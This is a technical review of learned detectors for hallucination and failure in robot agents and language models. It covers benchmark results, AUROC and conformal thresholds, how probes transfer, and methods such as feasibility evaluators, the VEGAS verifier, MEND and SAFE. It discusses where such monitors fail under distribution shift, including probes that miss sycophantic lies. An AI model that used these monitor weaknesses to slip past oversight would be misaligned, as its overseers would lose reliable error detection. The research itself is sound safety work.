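# Learned hallucination and failure detectors for embodied agents, and how well they generalise to new tasks

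## Hallucination, failure and how a learned detector works

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated environment, most often a robot arm. Many arms now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Suppose the instruction is to pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. The arm moves toward the bowl, closes its gripper just short of it, lifts, travels across the table, opens the gripper above the plate and stops. The task has failed, though each movement after the missed grasp would have been right if the arm had been holding the bowl.

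A failure detector is a program that continuously scores how likely the current attempt is to fail and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can write one by hand as a set of rules, while a learned detector is trained to score attempts using labelled recordings of good and bad ones. With a learned detector, engineers do not have to foresee every mistake, but the detector depends on its recordings, and failures on a new task, in a new room or on a new robot may look different from the recorded ones. Most of the labels record only whether the task succeeded, not whether the robot was acting on something that was not there.

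### Three meanings of hallucination

Broadly, an embodied hallucination is a plan or action based on an object, state or possibility that the environment does not contain. Published definitions are narrower and conflict with one another.

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, look at planning, where a language model reads a task and a list of the objects in the scene and writes out goals for the robot. A plan hallucinates if it mentions an object missing from the scene, or a state outside the permitted set. To provoke this, they altered the prompts of an existing benchmark in four ways:

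- Distractor injection adds an absent object to the instruction, such as a warning not to bump into a printer when the room has none.
- Object removal deletes from the scene list something that the task needs.
- Synonym substitution renames objects in the scene list, so that a bucket becomes a pail.
- Scene-task contradiction swaps the whole list for one from an unrelated scene, which leaves the task impossible.

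They ran 12 models on the resulting 2,574 prompts, which cover two simulated household environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The table gives the percentage of mentioned objects that did not exist in the VirtualHome scene.

| Model | Unaltered | Distractor | Object removed | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
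| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The synonym column is a somewhat questionable measure of hallucination. It counts a plan that writes "bucket" where the list has "pail". Downstream software may fail on the wrong name, but the planner has not invented an object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has its worst rate in this column. The contradiction column is closer to what most people would mean by "hallucination".

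These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. When the instruction named an object missing from the picture, six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases on average. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robot planning, abstained on 16.5 per cent of all the instructions. A prompt that explicitly allowed abstention raised its rate to about 90 per cent on a subset of the test. However, a planner that always abstained would score 100 per cent, because the test includes no instructions that a robot should carry out, so it doesn't measure how many sensible requests the prompted model would also turn down.

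Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, draw the line at physics instead. Let $s$ be the true state of the world and $a$ an action. Their function $f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)$ equals 1 if carrying out $a$ from $s$ respects the physical and environmental constraints, and 0 if it does not: the arm would pass through a table, say, or bend past its joint limits. The VLAs they study draw random noise $z$ and decode it into an action $\pi(s,z)$. An action hallucination is a draw that decodes to an invalid action, and its probability is

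$$H(s)=\Pr_z\left[f_{\text{phys}}(s,\pi(s,z))=0\right].$$

They prove that for some situations this probability cannot be zero. For example, a robot may be able to pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right, while every path in between collides with it. The noise comes from a connected space and the decoder is continuous, so the action changes gradually as the noise moves from a value that decodes to "left" to one that decodes to "right". Somewhere along the way, the action has to cross the island. The noise values that decode to a collision form an open set, so the model samples one with positive probability. More training data does not remove the problem, but the model can avoid it by dropping one of the two routes or by making a discrete choice between them before it generates the movement.

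The proof assumes the model has perfect information about the scene. Even then, the model can sample two different outputs from the same camera image, one safe and one that leads to a collision. A detector that uses only the model's encoding of the image cannot tell these outputs apart. At best, it can learn that the situation is risky.

Soh and Lim also define plan hallucination as a sequence of actions that either breaks a constraint or misses the goal. Under that definition, every failed attempt at a solvable task is a hallucination, so there is no longer a distinction between hallucination and failure.

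The robot with the missing bowl fits neither of these accounts very well, because the bowl exists and the movements are physically possible. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call its behaviour state hallucination, meaning that the VLA continues to act on a relation between robot and object that it never achieved. They distinguish three types by stage. In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in free space without touching the target. In a transport hallucination, the closed gripper moves toward the destination while the object stays behind. In a place hallucination, the empty gripper opens at the destination. Under these definitions, a bowl that slips out of the fingers is an ordinary grasp failure because the gripper touched it, but if the arm then moves toward the plate without the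 bowl, that is a transport hallucination.

Other papers use the word more broadly. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent hallucinations into reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) applies the term to imagined video that looks plausible but has diverged from reality. For a detector on a moving robot, the definition from Lee and colleagues is the most practical, because an observer can check each event against it.

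### Why failure labels are not hallucination labels

Lee and colleagues sort rollouts (recorded attempts at a task, from start to end) into clean success, hallucination failure and failure without hallucination. They tested two VLAs on simulated pick-and-place tasks: OpenVLA on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark and π0.5 on RoboCasa. Their published rates also imply a fourth, unnamed group of rollouts that contain a hallucination but still succeed, presumably because the arm tried again. The second and fourth rows below are calculated by subtraction.

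| Share of rollouts (%) | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 16.0 | 39.0 |
| Success despite hallucination | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Hallucination failure | 60.0 | 37.1 |
| Failure without hallucination | 14.0 | 21.0 |

A perfect failure detector would flag every failed rollout and no others. On OpenVLA, it would also detect hallucinations reasonably well. It would flag 74 of every 100 rollouts, of which 60 (81 per cent) contain a hallucination, and it would miss 10 of the 70 rollouts that contain one. On π0.5, only 64 per cent of the rollouts it flagged would contain a hallucination, because the robot makes a different mix of mistakes, and a new task can change that mix too.

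Robots fail in many ways that don't involve a hallucinated object. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), eight robotics experts watched recordings of a policy doing household tasks and listed collisions, navigation failures, sub-tasks done in the wrong order and objects put down in the wrong place. Failed grasps were the most common problem, mostly where the robot had no clear way to grip the object. A plan can also be wrong when it is free of hallucination and every object in it exists. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a model that is told to turn on a washing machine, finds none in the scene, and turns on the shower instead.

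Impossible instructions make the labels even less clear, because a success label gives the same zero to a robot that stopped and to one that kept pursuing the invalid goal until it failed. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eight VLAs tasks with a false premise and compared each rollout with one by the same model on the valid version. Completion of the original goal fell by at least 17.3 percentage points for every model. But when a model completed the valid task and failed the impossible one, the arm often still headed for the original target, and its first 20 actions stayed close to those of the normal run.

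A high score from a detector trained only on success labels supports only the claim that the current rollout resembles earlier ones that failed. The detector may well respond to state hallucination, because hallucination causes many failures, but it was also trained to give low scores to hallucinating rollouts that happened to succeed. Any stronger claim requires testing the detector against hallucination labels, which are hard to obtain. Lee and colleagues needed the simulator's record of every object's position in simulation, and observable contact between gripper and object on the physical robot.

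### From rollouts to alarms

To build a learned detector, the developer first collects rollouts by running the robot many times, in simulation or in a laboratory, until there are enough failures as well as successes. The developer then labels each rollout. The label that takes the least work is a single bit, success or failure, which a simulator can supply automatically. It takes more work to mark the failure onset, the moment at which the decisive mistake becomes apparent or a human would step in. With only the single bit, the competent first half of a failed rollout is also labelled as bad behaviour, and the detector has to infer where the mistake occurred.

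The developer then trains a classifier to score each moment of a rollout. One kind, a probe, is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger model, which is left unchanged. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) works this way, using a VLA's internal features. Other monitors judge camera images from outside, or learn from the moments when a human operator took over, as *Body and Soul* (2026) describes. Unlike a probe, an outside monitor doesn't need access to the VLA's internals, but it has to recognise problems from visible signs.

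The last part of the detector is a threshold, above which the robot stops, retries or calls someone. An alarm can still come too late to be useful, and it does not determine how the robot should recover. Recovery was the bottleneck in the systems that *Body and Soul* analyses.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of three metrics that recur in evaluations. It is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. If two failed rollouts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three successful ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

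The false-positive rate, the share of successful rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm, depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the example detector catches both failures but raises a false alarm in one of three successes. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, here (1 + 2/3)/2, again 0.83. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but misses one of the failures, so balanced accuracy drops to 0.75 while the AUROC stays the same. Plain accuracy would be misleading for a reliable robot. If 95 of 100 rollouts succeed, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95 per cent accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5.

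### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past cases so as to bound the error rate, provided that new cases resemble the past ones. Suppose an operator will tolerate alarms in at most 10 per cent of successful rollouts, and has 99 successful rollouts that played no part in training. The operator runs the detector on all of them, notes the highest score that each one reached, and sorts the 99 numbers. With $n$ rollouts and an error limit $\alpha$, the rule takes the score at rank

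$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.9\rceil=90.$$

The threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the alarm sounds only above it.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. Ten of those places, 91 to 100, lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 99 rollouts the operator might have collected. For the one set the operator has, the long-run rate will typically be between about 7 and 13 per cent. The calculation also does not take failures into account, so a detector that produced random numbers would meet the 10 per cent limit and catch about one failure in ten.

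All of this rests on the phrase "from the same source". Move the robot to a dimmer kitchen where it still succeeds, but where its successful rollouts draw higher scores. If 40 in a hundred now peak above the old threshold, the false-positive rate is 40 per cent, and nothing in the arithmetic gives warning. The AUROC may not change at all if the failures' scores have risen by the same amount. A detector can therefore keep its ranking on a new task and still be unusable at its old threshold, which is a reason to ask for both numbers. Pooling causes a quieter version of the same trouble: 99 rollouts from ten tasks bound the rate for that mixture, and one awkward task can set off far more alarms than the limit so long as the other nine set off fewer. (Some detectors, SAFE among them, let the threshold vary over the course of a rollout, which does not lift the requirement.)

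### The record of probes in text models

Researchers tried to detect errors from a model's activations on text before they tried it on robots, and they have studied transfer for longer there. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using the activations of one layer of a language model, and always tested it on a topic it had not seen. Average accuracy was 71 to 83 per cent, depending on the language model. For OPT-6.7b, the model with the lower average, accuracy varied widely between topics, with 81 per cent on cities and 61 per cent on animals, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

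Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained probes on ten datasets, ranging from trivia to arithmetic to film reviews, and tested them on one another's datasets, counting any wrong answer as a hallucination. The probes did well on the tasks they were trained on, with an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on arithmetic for one model. Most stayed above 0.5 on other tasks, but a simple baseline that uses only the probabilities of the model's output words did about as well, so most of the signal that transferred was available without a probe. The probes beat the baseline only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. The scoring was also generous because it counted a reversed signal as a success, even though a detector with a reversed signal would raise its alarms on correct answers.

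Studies from 2025 and 2026 don't settle how well detectors generalise, but they show that detectors often work well on data similar to their training data. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a linear probe lost little accuracy when moved between news datasets. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained probes on one of three question-answering datasets and tested them on another, and they beat chance in all six pairings. A probe trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.969 for a probe trained on those questions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), switching to text from a different language model usually lowered the score by only 0.02 to 0.04.

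Detectors transfer poorly between very different domains. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on five small models in six domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Some of that gap may have little to do with hallucination, because the domains also differ in the form of the answer, and repeated training runs on the same data selected only moderately similar sets of neurons.

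How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to how well a detector will transfer between them. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that performance fell substantially even between question-answering tasks of similar structure. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on one collection of model outputs, RAGTruth, scored 0.837 to 0.943 on the question-answering part of another, HaluEval, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though RAGTruth contains summaries. Small changes of wording can matter more than large changes of style. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that a classifier trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) likewise finds that negation and a change of corpus reduce performance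 on medical questions, while a change of register mostly does not.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation so far. It proposes that a language model holds several directions of truth, some general and some specific to a domain, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a blend of them. The paper's probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, but their AUROC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to please the user. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one, so there was a general signal that training on one domain had failed to isolate. This remedy needs labels from each domain, which means those domains are no longer unseen. The paper's measure of similarity between probes predicts transfer almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$), but computing it requires a probe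 already trained on the target domain, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for forecasting it.

The text results may not carry over in detail to robots, because a robot's mistakes are physical and stretch over time. But they give reason to distrust a single score on "unseen tasks" until we know how much those tasks differ from the training set. They also suggest that more varied training data may help more than a more sophisticated classifier.

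### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use. Researchers test robot detectors under several kinds of shift, and real deployments tend to involve more than one at a time.

- **New task.** The robot and its repertoire stay the same, and the instruction or the objects change: the bowl goes on the stove instead of the plate. Reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing all occurred in training, so this is often a short move.
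- **New skill.** The task calls for a motion that the training rollouts lack, such as opening a drawer when the detector has only met pick-and-place. Failure itself may take a new form.
- **New disturbance.** The task is familiar, but the lighting, the background or the camera position has changed. The robot may cope and the detector may not, or the other way round.
- **New robot.** The arm, the gripper or the VLA behind them changes. A probe faces a particular obstacle, because another VLA's activations have a different meaning and often a different number of dimensions, so the probe may not run at all without retraining.
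- **Simulation to reality.** Simulators supply failures and exact labels cheaply. Physical cameras, friction and slippage then produce rollouts that differ from the simulated ones in many small ways at once.

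## Rejecting impossible goals and wrong plans before the agent moves

Some detectors work before the robot moves, when the agent has only proposed a goal or an action. Recovering from a rejection is easier at that point than in the middle of a rollout, because the agent can propose something else and has not yet dropped or knocked over anything.

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, train a detector on whether the agent can reach a state it has imagined, which is close to a direct label of hallucination. Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, train theirs on whether an action would advance the task. This label covers both absent objects and misunderstandings of the instruction. Neither detector learns from the success-or-failure label that most failure detectors use.

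### Goals that the agent cannot reach

Some agents plan by imagining a state of the world, called a target, and working out whether reaching it would help. The target is proposed by a generator, a neural network trained on the agent's past experience, and it may be impossible.

To study the problem, Zhao and colleagues built a grid game called SwordShieldMonster. The agent crosses a field with lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then fights a monster. The attempt ends if the agent steps into lava or meets the monster without both items. The agent can never put an item down.

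In this game, the generator can propose two kinds of impossible target. A permanently impossible target is a state that the game does not contain, such as a board with no agent on it. A temporarily impossible target is a real state that the agent can no longer reach. For example, once the agent holds the sword, it cannot reach any state in which it holds only the shield for the rest of the attempt. A detector that examined only the target would miss this second kind, because it depends on the agent's current situation. In HEAL, by contrast, a list of the objects in the room was enough to decide whether a plan contained a hallucination.

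The detector, which Zhao and colleagues call a feasibility evaluator, is a small three-layer network. It takes in the current state and a target, and outputs a histogram over the number of steps the agent would need to reach the target with its current behaviour. Whether a target counts as impossible therefore depends on the agent. For example, a target may be out of reach for an agent that has not yet learned to avoid lava.

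Let $D(s,g)$ be the number of steps from state $s$ to target $g$. For each recorded step, from $s$ to the next state $s'$, training moves the estimate toward

$$D(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D(s',g),$$

where $D(s',g)$ is 0 if $s'$ matches the target, and infinite if the attempt ended at $s'$ without a match.

Suppose the target is three squares away along a corridor. The last step enters the target, so the square before it gets an estimate of 1 + 0 = 1. The square before that gets 1 + 1 = 2, and the starting square gets 3. No step ever enters an impossible target, so no square gets an estimate based on that 0. If the network starts with a guess of 4 everywhere, the rule replaces it with 5, then with 6, and the estimate climbs to the top of the scale without anyone having to label the target as impossible.

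Because the output is a histogram, one network can serve planners with different deadlines. The chance of reaching the target within $\tau$ steps is the sum of the first $\tau$ bars:

$$P(D\le\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}P(D=t).$$

The first bar is enough for an agent that imagines only the next moment, but one that imagines distant subgoals needs more. The evaluator in the experiments had 16 bars, and the last one covers everything from sixteen steps to never, so a reachable target sixteen or more steps away looks much like an impossible one.

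### Where the impossible examples come from

To apply the rule, the evaluator needs pairs of a state and a target. These usually come from hindsight relabelling, which takes a step from a recorded rollout, picks another state from the same rollout, and treats that state as the agent's target. This provides many reachable targets without collecting more data.

It also means that every target in the training data is a state the agent actually visited. A board with no agent on it never appears, and many temporarily impossible targets are missing too. If the agent takes the sword before the shield, the rollout contains states with neither item, only the sword, and both, but none with only the shield. The network still outputs a number for such a target by extrapolating from similar states, and an imagined state can closely resemble reachable ones. More training of the same sort does not help,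 because the data still lacks these cases.

Zhao and colleagues fill the gap with two further sources of targets:

- PERTASK draws on every earlier rollout of the same task. In some other rollout the agent took the shield first, so the evaluator can now pair "sword only" with "shield only", and the estimate for that pair climbs.
- GENERATE takes a fresh target from the agent's own generator. This supplies permanently impossible states, which no recording contains, and it keeps pace with the generator as the generator changes.

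By default, half of the targets come from the same rollout and a quarter from each of the two new sources. The generated targets are also unlabelled. Some are reachable, and the update rule gradually separates these from the rest.

The method needs a test of whether a state matches a target. This is a trivial comparison in a grid game, but a robot with cameras needs a specially designed test because no two images are identical. Zhao and colleagues designed one for DreamerV2, an agent that plans in a learned encoding of images. Their test combines the statistical distance between two encodings with a check that the agent predicts similar rewards for both. They lacked the computing power to get results with it, so the evidence for the evaluator comes from grid games.

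### Results on unseen grids

Zhao and colleagues attached the evaluator to three existing agents. Skipper builds a graph of candidate subgoals and picks a route through it. LEAP searches for a single chain of subgoals to the goal. Dyna generates only the next state and uses it as extra training in estimating how good each state is. It skips this training if the evaluator estimates a less than 5 per cent chance that the generated state is one step away.

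In the main experiment, Skipper trained on 50 layouts of a 12 × 12 grid for 1.5 million steps and was then tested on 80 new layouts. The lava setting was 0.4 in training and ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 in the test, and the agent always started far from the monster with neither item. Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment with 20 random seeds. The grids are small enough that they could calculate the true distance to any target and check the evaluator against it.

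About 3 per cent of the generator's targets were permanently impossible and about 5 per cent temporarily so. These low rates matter more when a plan strings several targets together. If each chain consisted of three independent draws, $1-0.92^3$, or 22 per cent, of chains would contain at least one impossible subgoal. The true share could well be higher, because a planner that searches for short chains will tend to favour those that rely on impossible shortcuts. LEAP failed so often on the full-size grid that Zhao and colleagues moved its test to an 8 × 8 one.

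With the evaluator, Skipper estimated distances to both kinds of impossible target much more accurately. Skipper and LEAP both chose impossible subgoals less often and succeeded more often on unseen layouts. The same happened in a second game, RandDistShift, where the agent starts with both items and only permanently impossible targets can occur. Dyna also improved, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on its training layouts.

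It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from rejecting hallucinations, because the additional training pairs also train the evaluator on distant but reachable targets. In SwordShieldMonster, LEAP did best with a mixture that left out PERTASK, even though temporarily impossible targets are the main difficulty in that game. Zhao and colleagues think this is because that mixture gave the best distance estimates for reachable subgoals. The test on unseen layouts measures the agent's success, not the detector's accuracy, so it can't separate the two effects.

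The best mixture also varied by environment. Skipper did best with more PERTASK in SwordShieldMonster and with more GENERATE in RandDistShift. The default mixture is a hedge for engineers who don't know which impossible targets to expect.

Zhao (2025) gives a fuller account of the same experiments in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and expects the evaluator to generalise to new situations "with consistent dynamics", which is a substantial restriction. The lava moves between layouts but the rules stay the same, so the test covers new tasks but not new skills. If a new version of the game let the agent put the sword down, many targets the evaluator had learned to reject would become reachable, and its estimates would be wrong until it had trained on the new rules.

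### A verifier trained on invented mistakes

Household agents can also make more ordinary mistakes, such as choosing a sponge when asked to fetch a sports object. The sponge is real and within reach, so a feasibility evaluator would not catch this mistake.

Singhi and colleagues built a system called VEGAS to catch mistakes of this kind. Its agent is a vision-language model (VLM) that takes in a camera image, writes out some reasoning and names an action, such as picking up an apple or going to the table. A simulator then carries out the action without error, so only the choice of action can be wrong. State hallucination after a missed grasp, as with the missing bowl, therefore hardly arises.

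A verifier needs examples of wrong actions, but datasets of household tasks consist mostly of successes. Singhi and colleagues therefore gave a language model, OpenAI's o3, a successful rollout and asked for a new version in which the agent makes a mistake, such as taking the wrong object, putting it in the wrong place, or trying to use a microwave without opening it first. Other researchers address the same shortage by making failure videos.

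The prompt in the supplement to *Think Twice, Act Once* requires mistakes that are close to correct, such as substituting an orange, rather than a remote control, for an apple. The mistake has to begin in the agent's reasoning, and the agent must not seem to notice it. For every action in both versions, o3 also wrote an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the action advances the task.

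In one example, the instruction is to grab a tennis racket and turn on a lamp. The invented agent mistakes the racket for a baseball bat, searches for the bat, tries to pick it up, finds the lamp and switches it off. The verdict is "no" for every step except finding the lamp. The scene contains no baseball bat, so this failure involves a hallucinated object. In another example, the agent brings a wine bottle instead of a vase. The bottle exists, but the verdicts are again "no". The labels therefore mix hallucination with other errors, and they rest on o3's judgement of what would happen rather than on recorded outcomes.

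Singhi and colleagues took about 4,500 successful rollouts from the LangR benchmark and 6,500 from the ALFRED benchmark, and paired each with one invented failure. They drew equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions from these and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM, to reproduce the explanations and verdicts. The agent is a separately trained copy of the same model.

At each step, the agent samples 16 candidate actions, each with its reasoning. The verifier receives the instruction, the earlier actions, the current image and one candidate, and generates five separate verdicts on it. The candidate's score is the share of "yes" verdicts, and the robot carries out the candidate with the highest score. If picking up the sponge gets one "yes" out of five and searching the sofa gets four, the robot searches the sofa. This takes 96 model calls per step instead of one. Many of the calls run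 in parallel, so the time per step rises only from 3 to 8 seconds.

VEGAS has no threshold, so it never raises an alarm. Even if all 16 candidates score zero, the robot carries out one of them. The evidence for the verifier is therefore indirect. Singhi and colleagues report the agent's task completion rate with and without it, but no false-positive rate or AUROC.

### Results by kind of generalisation

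LangR tests the agent in unseen homes on eight kinds of instruction, with 100 instructions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The untrained verifier is the same VLM without the training on invented mistakes.

| What is new in the test | Agent alone | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Object described by its use ("sports object") | 50 | 50 | 52 |
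| Irrelevant text added | 85 | 85 | 92 |
| Object described by its looks ("curved yellow fruit") | 59 | 48 | 62 |
| Three objects to move, where training had two | 64 | 65 | 82 |
| New pairings of instruction and object | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Every object of a kind | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Conditional ("if the fridge is open") | 42 | 40 | 48 |
| Average | 65 | 64 | 71 |

The untrained verifier did not help on average, so all of the average gain came from training on invented mistakes. When the instruction described an object by its looks, the untrained verifier lowered the agent's score by 11 points, so choosing among 16 candidates with a poor judge can evidently be worse than taking the agent's first choice. Extra sampling alone does not explain the gain either, because Singhi and colleagues gave a simple majority vote the same number of model calls on EB-ALFRED, a test set built from ALFRED, and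 it improved the agent less than the trained verifier did.

The gain is uneven, though. Tasks with three objects account for 18 of the 46 points gained across the eight rows. These are longer versions of training tasks and use familiar skills. The agent gains less where the instruction contains a new idea, such as finding every object of a kind, and it still fails two thirds of those tasks. Differences of two or three points on 100 instructions are too small to mean much.

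A verifier of this sort also can't select a correct action when none of the candidates it receives is correct. With o3 as the grader, 89 per cent of sets of ten candidates contained at least one correct action.

On EB-ALFRED, average success rose from 44 to 49 per cent with the trained verifier and stayed at 44 with the untrained one. Success on long tasks rose from 22 to 34 per cent, but on tasks that identify objects by their appearance it fell from 48 to 41. When Singhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different VLM, Gemma-3-4B, average success rose from 48 to 51 per cent, but success on long tasks fell from 28 to 25. Each category has only 50 instructions, so the large gain on long tasks may not be reliable.

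The verifier did transfer to agents it had not been trained with. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model more than twenty times its size, from 30 to 38 per cent, and that of InternVL-3.5-38B from 24 to 35 per cent. Unlike a probe, the verifier needs only the image, the instruction and the agent's text.

The verifier may not need the image. When Singhi and colleagues trained a version without it, average success stayed at 71 per cent on LangR and fell only slightly on EB-ALFRED, from 49 to 47.5 per cent. They point out that the text-only verifier can still read a description of the scene in the agent's reasoning. But the verifier is supposed to catch that same agent's mistakes. If the agent writes that there is a mug on the table and there is none, a text-only verifier has little evidence of the error. These results show that the verifier can check a plan against an instruction,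 but they are weak evidence that it can check a plan against the actual scene.

Individual verdicts fit this reading. In one case, the instruction asks for a spoon, but the agent looks for a ladle, which is not in the scene. The verifier rejects the action because a ladle is not a spoon, without mentioning that the ladle is absent. In another, the agent tries to put down a bowl that it never picked up. The verifier correctly flags that the robot is holding nothing, but the agent's own reasoning had already listed picking up the bowl as still to do. The verifier also makes mistakes. When the instruction calls for a "flipping tool" (a spatula) and the agent decides to look for a knife, the verifier accepts the knife as a flipping tool.

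### Detection without labels

The feasibility evaluator and the verifier both need examples of bad proposals, even if a program produces them. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) does not need such examples. It uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. The prediction is a grid of vectors, one for each image patch. A prediction counts as hallucinated if the environment could never produce it from the current state with that action, for example if a wall dissolves or the agent jumps across a maze.

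MEND trains a second network on real transitions only. It takes a state $z_t$ and the state $z_{t+1}$ that really followed, adds random noise $\varepsilon$ of scale $\sigma$ to the latter, and trains the network $s_\theta$ to point back toward the real state by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2\left\|s_\theta(z_{t+1}+\sigma\varepsilon\mid z_t,\sigma)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right\|^2\right].$$

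Minimising the loss trains the network to output a vector close to $-\varepsilon/\sigma$, which points opposite to the noise. At run time, the network receives the world model's prediction instead of the noisy state. A plausible prediction should need little correction and so produce a short vector, while a long one suggests a hallucination. The squared length is the detection score, and the lengths for individual patches indicate where the error is.

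Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on two simulated navigation tasks. Its AUROC was 0.801 on Wall and 0.691 on PointMaze. A much simpler detector, which fits a single bell curve to valid states, scored 0.648 and 0.631, so MEND was clearly better on Wall but only a little better on PointMaze.

These scores concern prediction error, not task success or human judgements of hallucination. To label the test data, Alrasheed and colleagues sorted the predictions by their distance from what happened and counted the worse half as incorrect. The cutoff is arbitrary, though they report that moving it makes little difference. Prediction error is a reasonable stand-in for hallucination in these two environments, where each action has exactly one outcome. In a room with people walking about, it would penalise predictions of things that could have happened but did not.

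MEND also does not use the action. It can flag a state that no action could produce, but if the agent turns left and the model predicts the result of turning right, the predicted state is reachable, so MEND may miss the error. A separate detector for such mismatches between action and prediction scored 0.490, no better than guessing.

MEND's training is label-free, but its alarm also needs a set of predictions known to be correct, which it uses to standardise its scores. The robot can collect these without human labelling by waiting one step and comparing each prediction with what happened.

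*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* provides larger-scale evidence, using three signals from the world model itself without training a detector. The first is how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and encoded again. The second is how unsettled the prediction is while the model generates it, and the third is how much the prediction varies between random seeds. On 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 tasks, each signal correlated at about 0.80 with the error of the imagined sequence.

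The world model had trained on those 200 tasks. For ten unseen tasks, only averages are available, and in these the signal mostly rises and falls with the error. The re-encoding signal averaged 3.77 on the unseen tasks, where the imagined sequences were much worse than repeating the last real frame. After the whole model was trained further on data from those tasks, the signal fell to 0.98 and the sequences became better than the repeated frame. But when only the part that predicts the next state was trained further, on data from random actions, the sequences improved slightly while the signal rose to 4.17. A change in the signal on a new task therefore does not reliably indicate a change in the error.

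For imagined states, human labels look unnecessary because the actual state can be observed one step later. Alrasheed and colleagues do not compare MEND with a detector trained on labelled errors, so it is unknown how much accuracy MEND loses by not using them. In VEGAS, however, a verifier without examples of wrong actions did not improve the agent's average success. Picking up the sponge leads to a possible next state and is wrong only because of the instruction, so a detector that learns only from real transitions cannot identify the error.

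## SAFE: one detector for many robot tasks

Once the arm is moving, a detector has to assess behaviour rather than proposals. Until 2025, researchers trained and tested most such detectors on one task or a handful. That suits a robot with a fixed job, but a VLA accepts any written instruction, and nobody can record failures for every possible instruction. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a single detector on several tasks and tests it on tasks that were not in its training data. The training labels record only whether the task succeeded, so the detector's scores indicate task failure, not hallucination as such.

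### The failure zone

The method grew out of a plot of features from π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs its movements as a string of tokens. Gu and colleagues ran the model on ten simulated household tasks and saved the features it computes just before each action. They used t-SNE to draw each set of features as a dot in two dimensions, with similar sets placed close together where possible. The dots from failed rollouts gathered in one region, which they call the failure zone, even though the rollouts came from different tasks. Dots from successful rollouts stayed outside it. In one example, the robot accidentally drops a pot and its dots move into the zone.

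t-SNE receives no labels, so it cannot have arranged the dots to match the outcomes. The picture is real evidence that the features of this policy's failures resemble one another across tasks.

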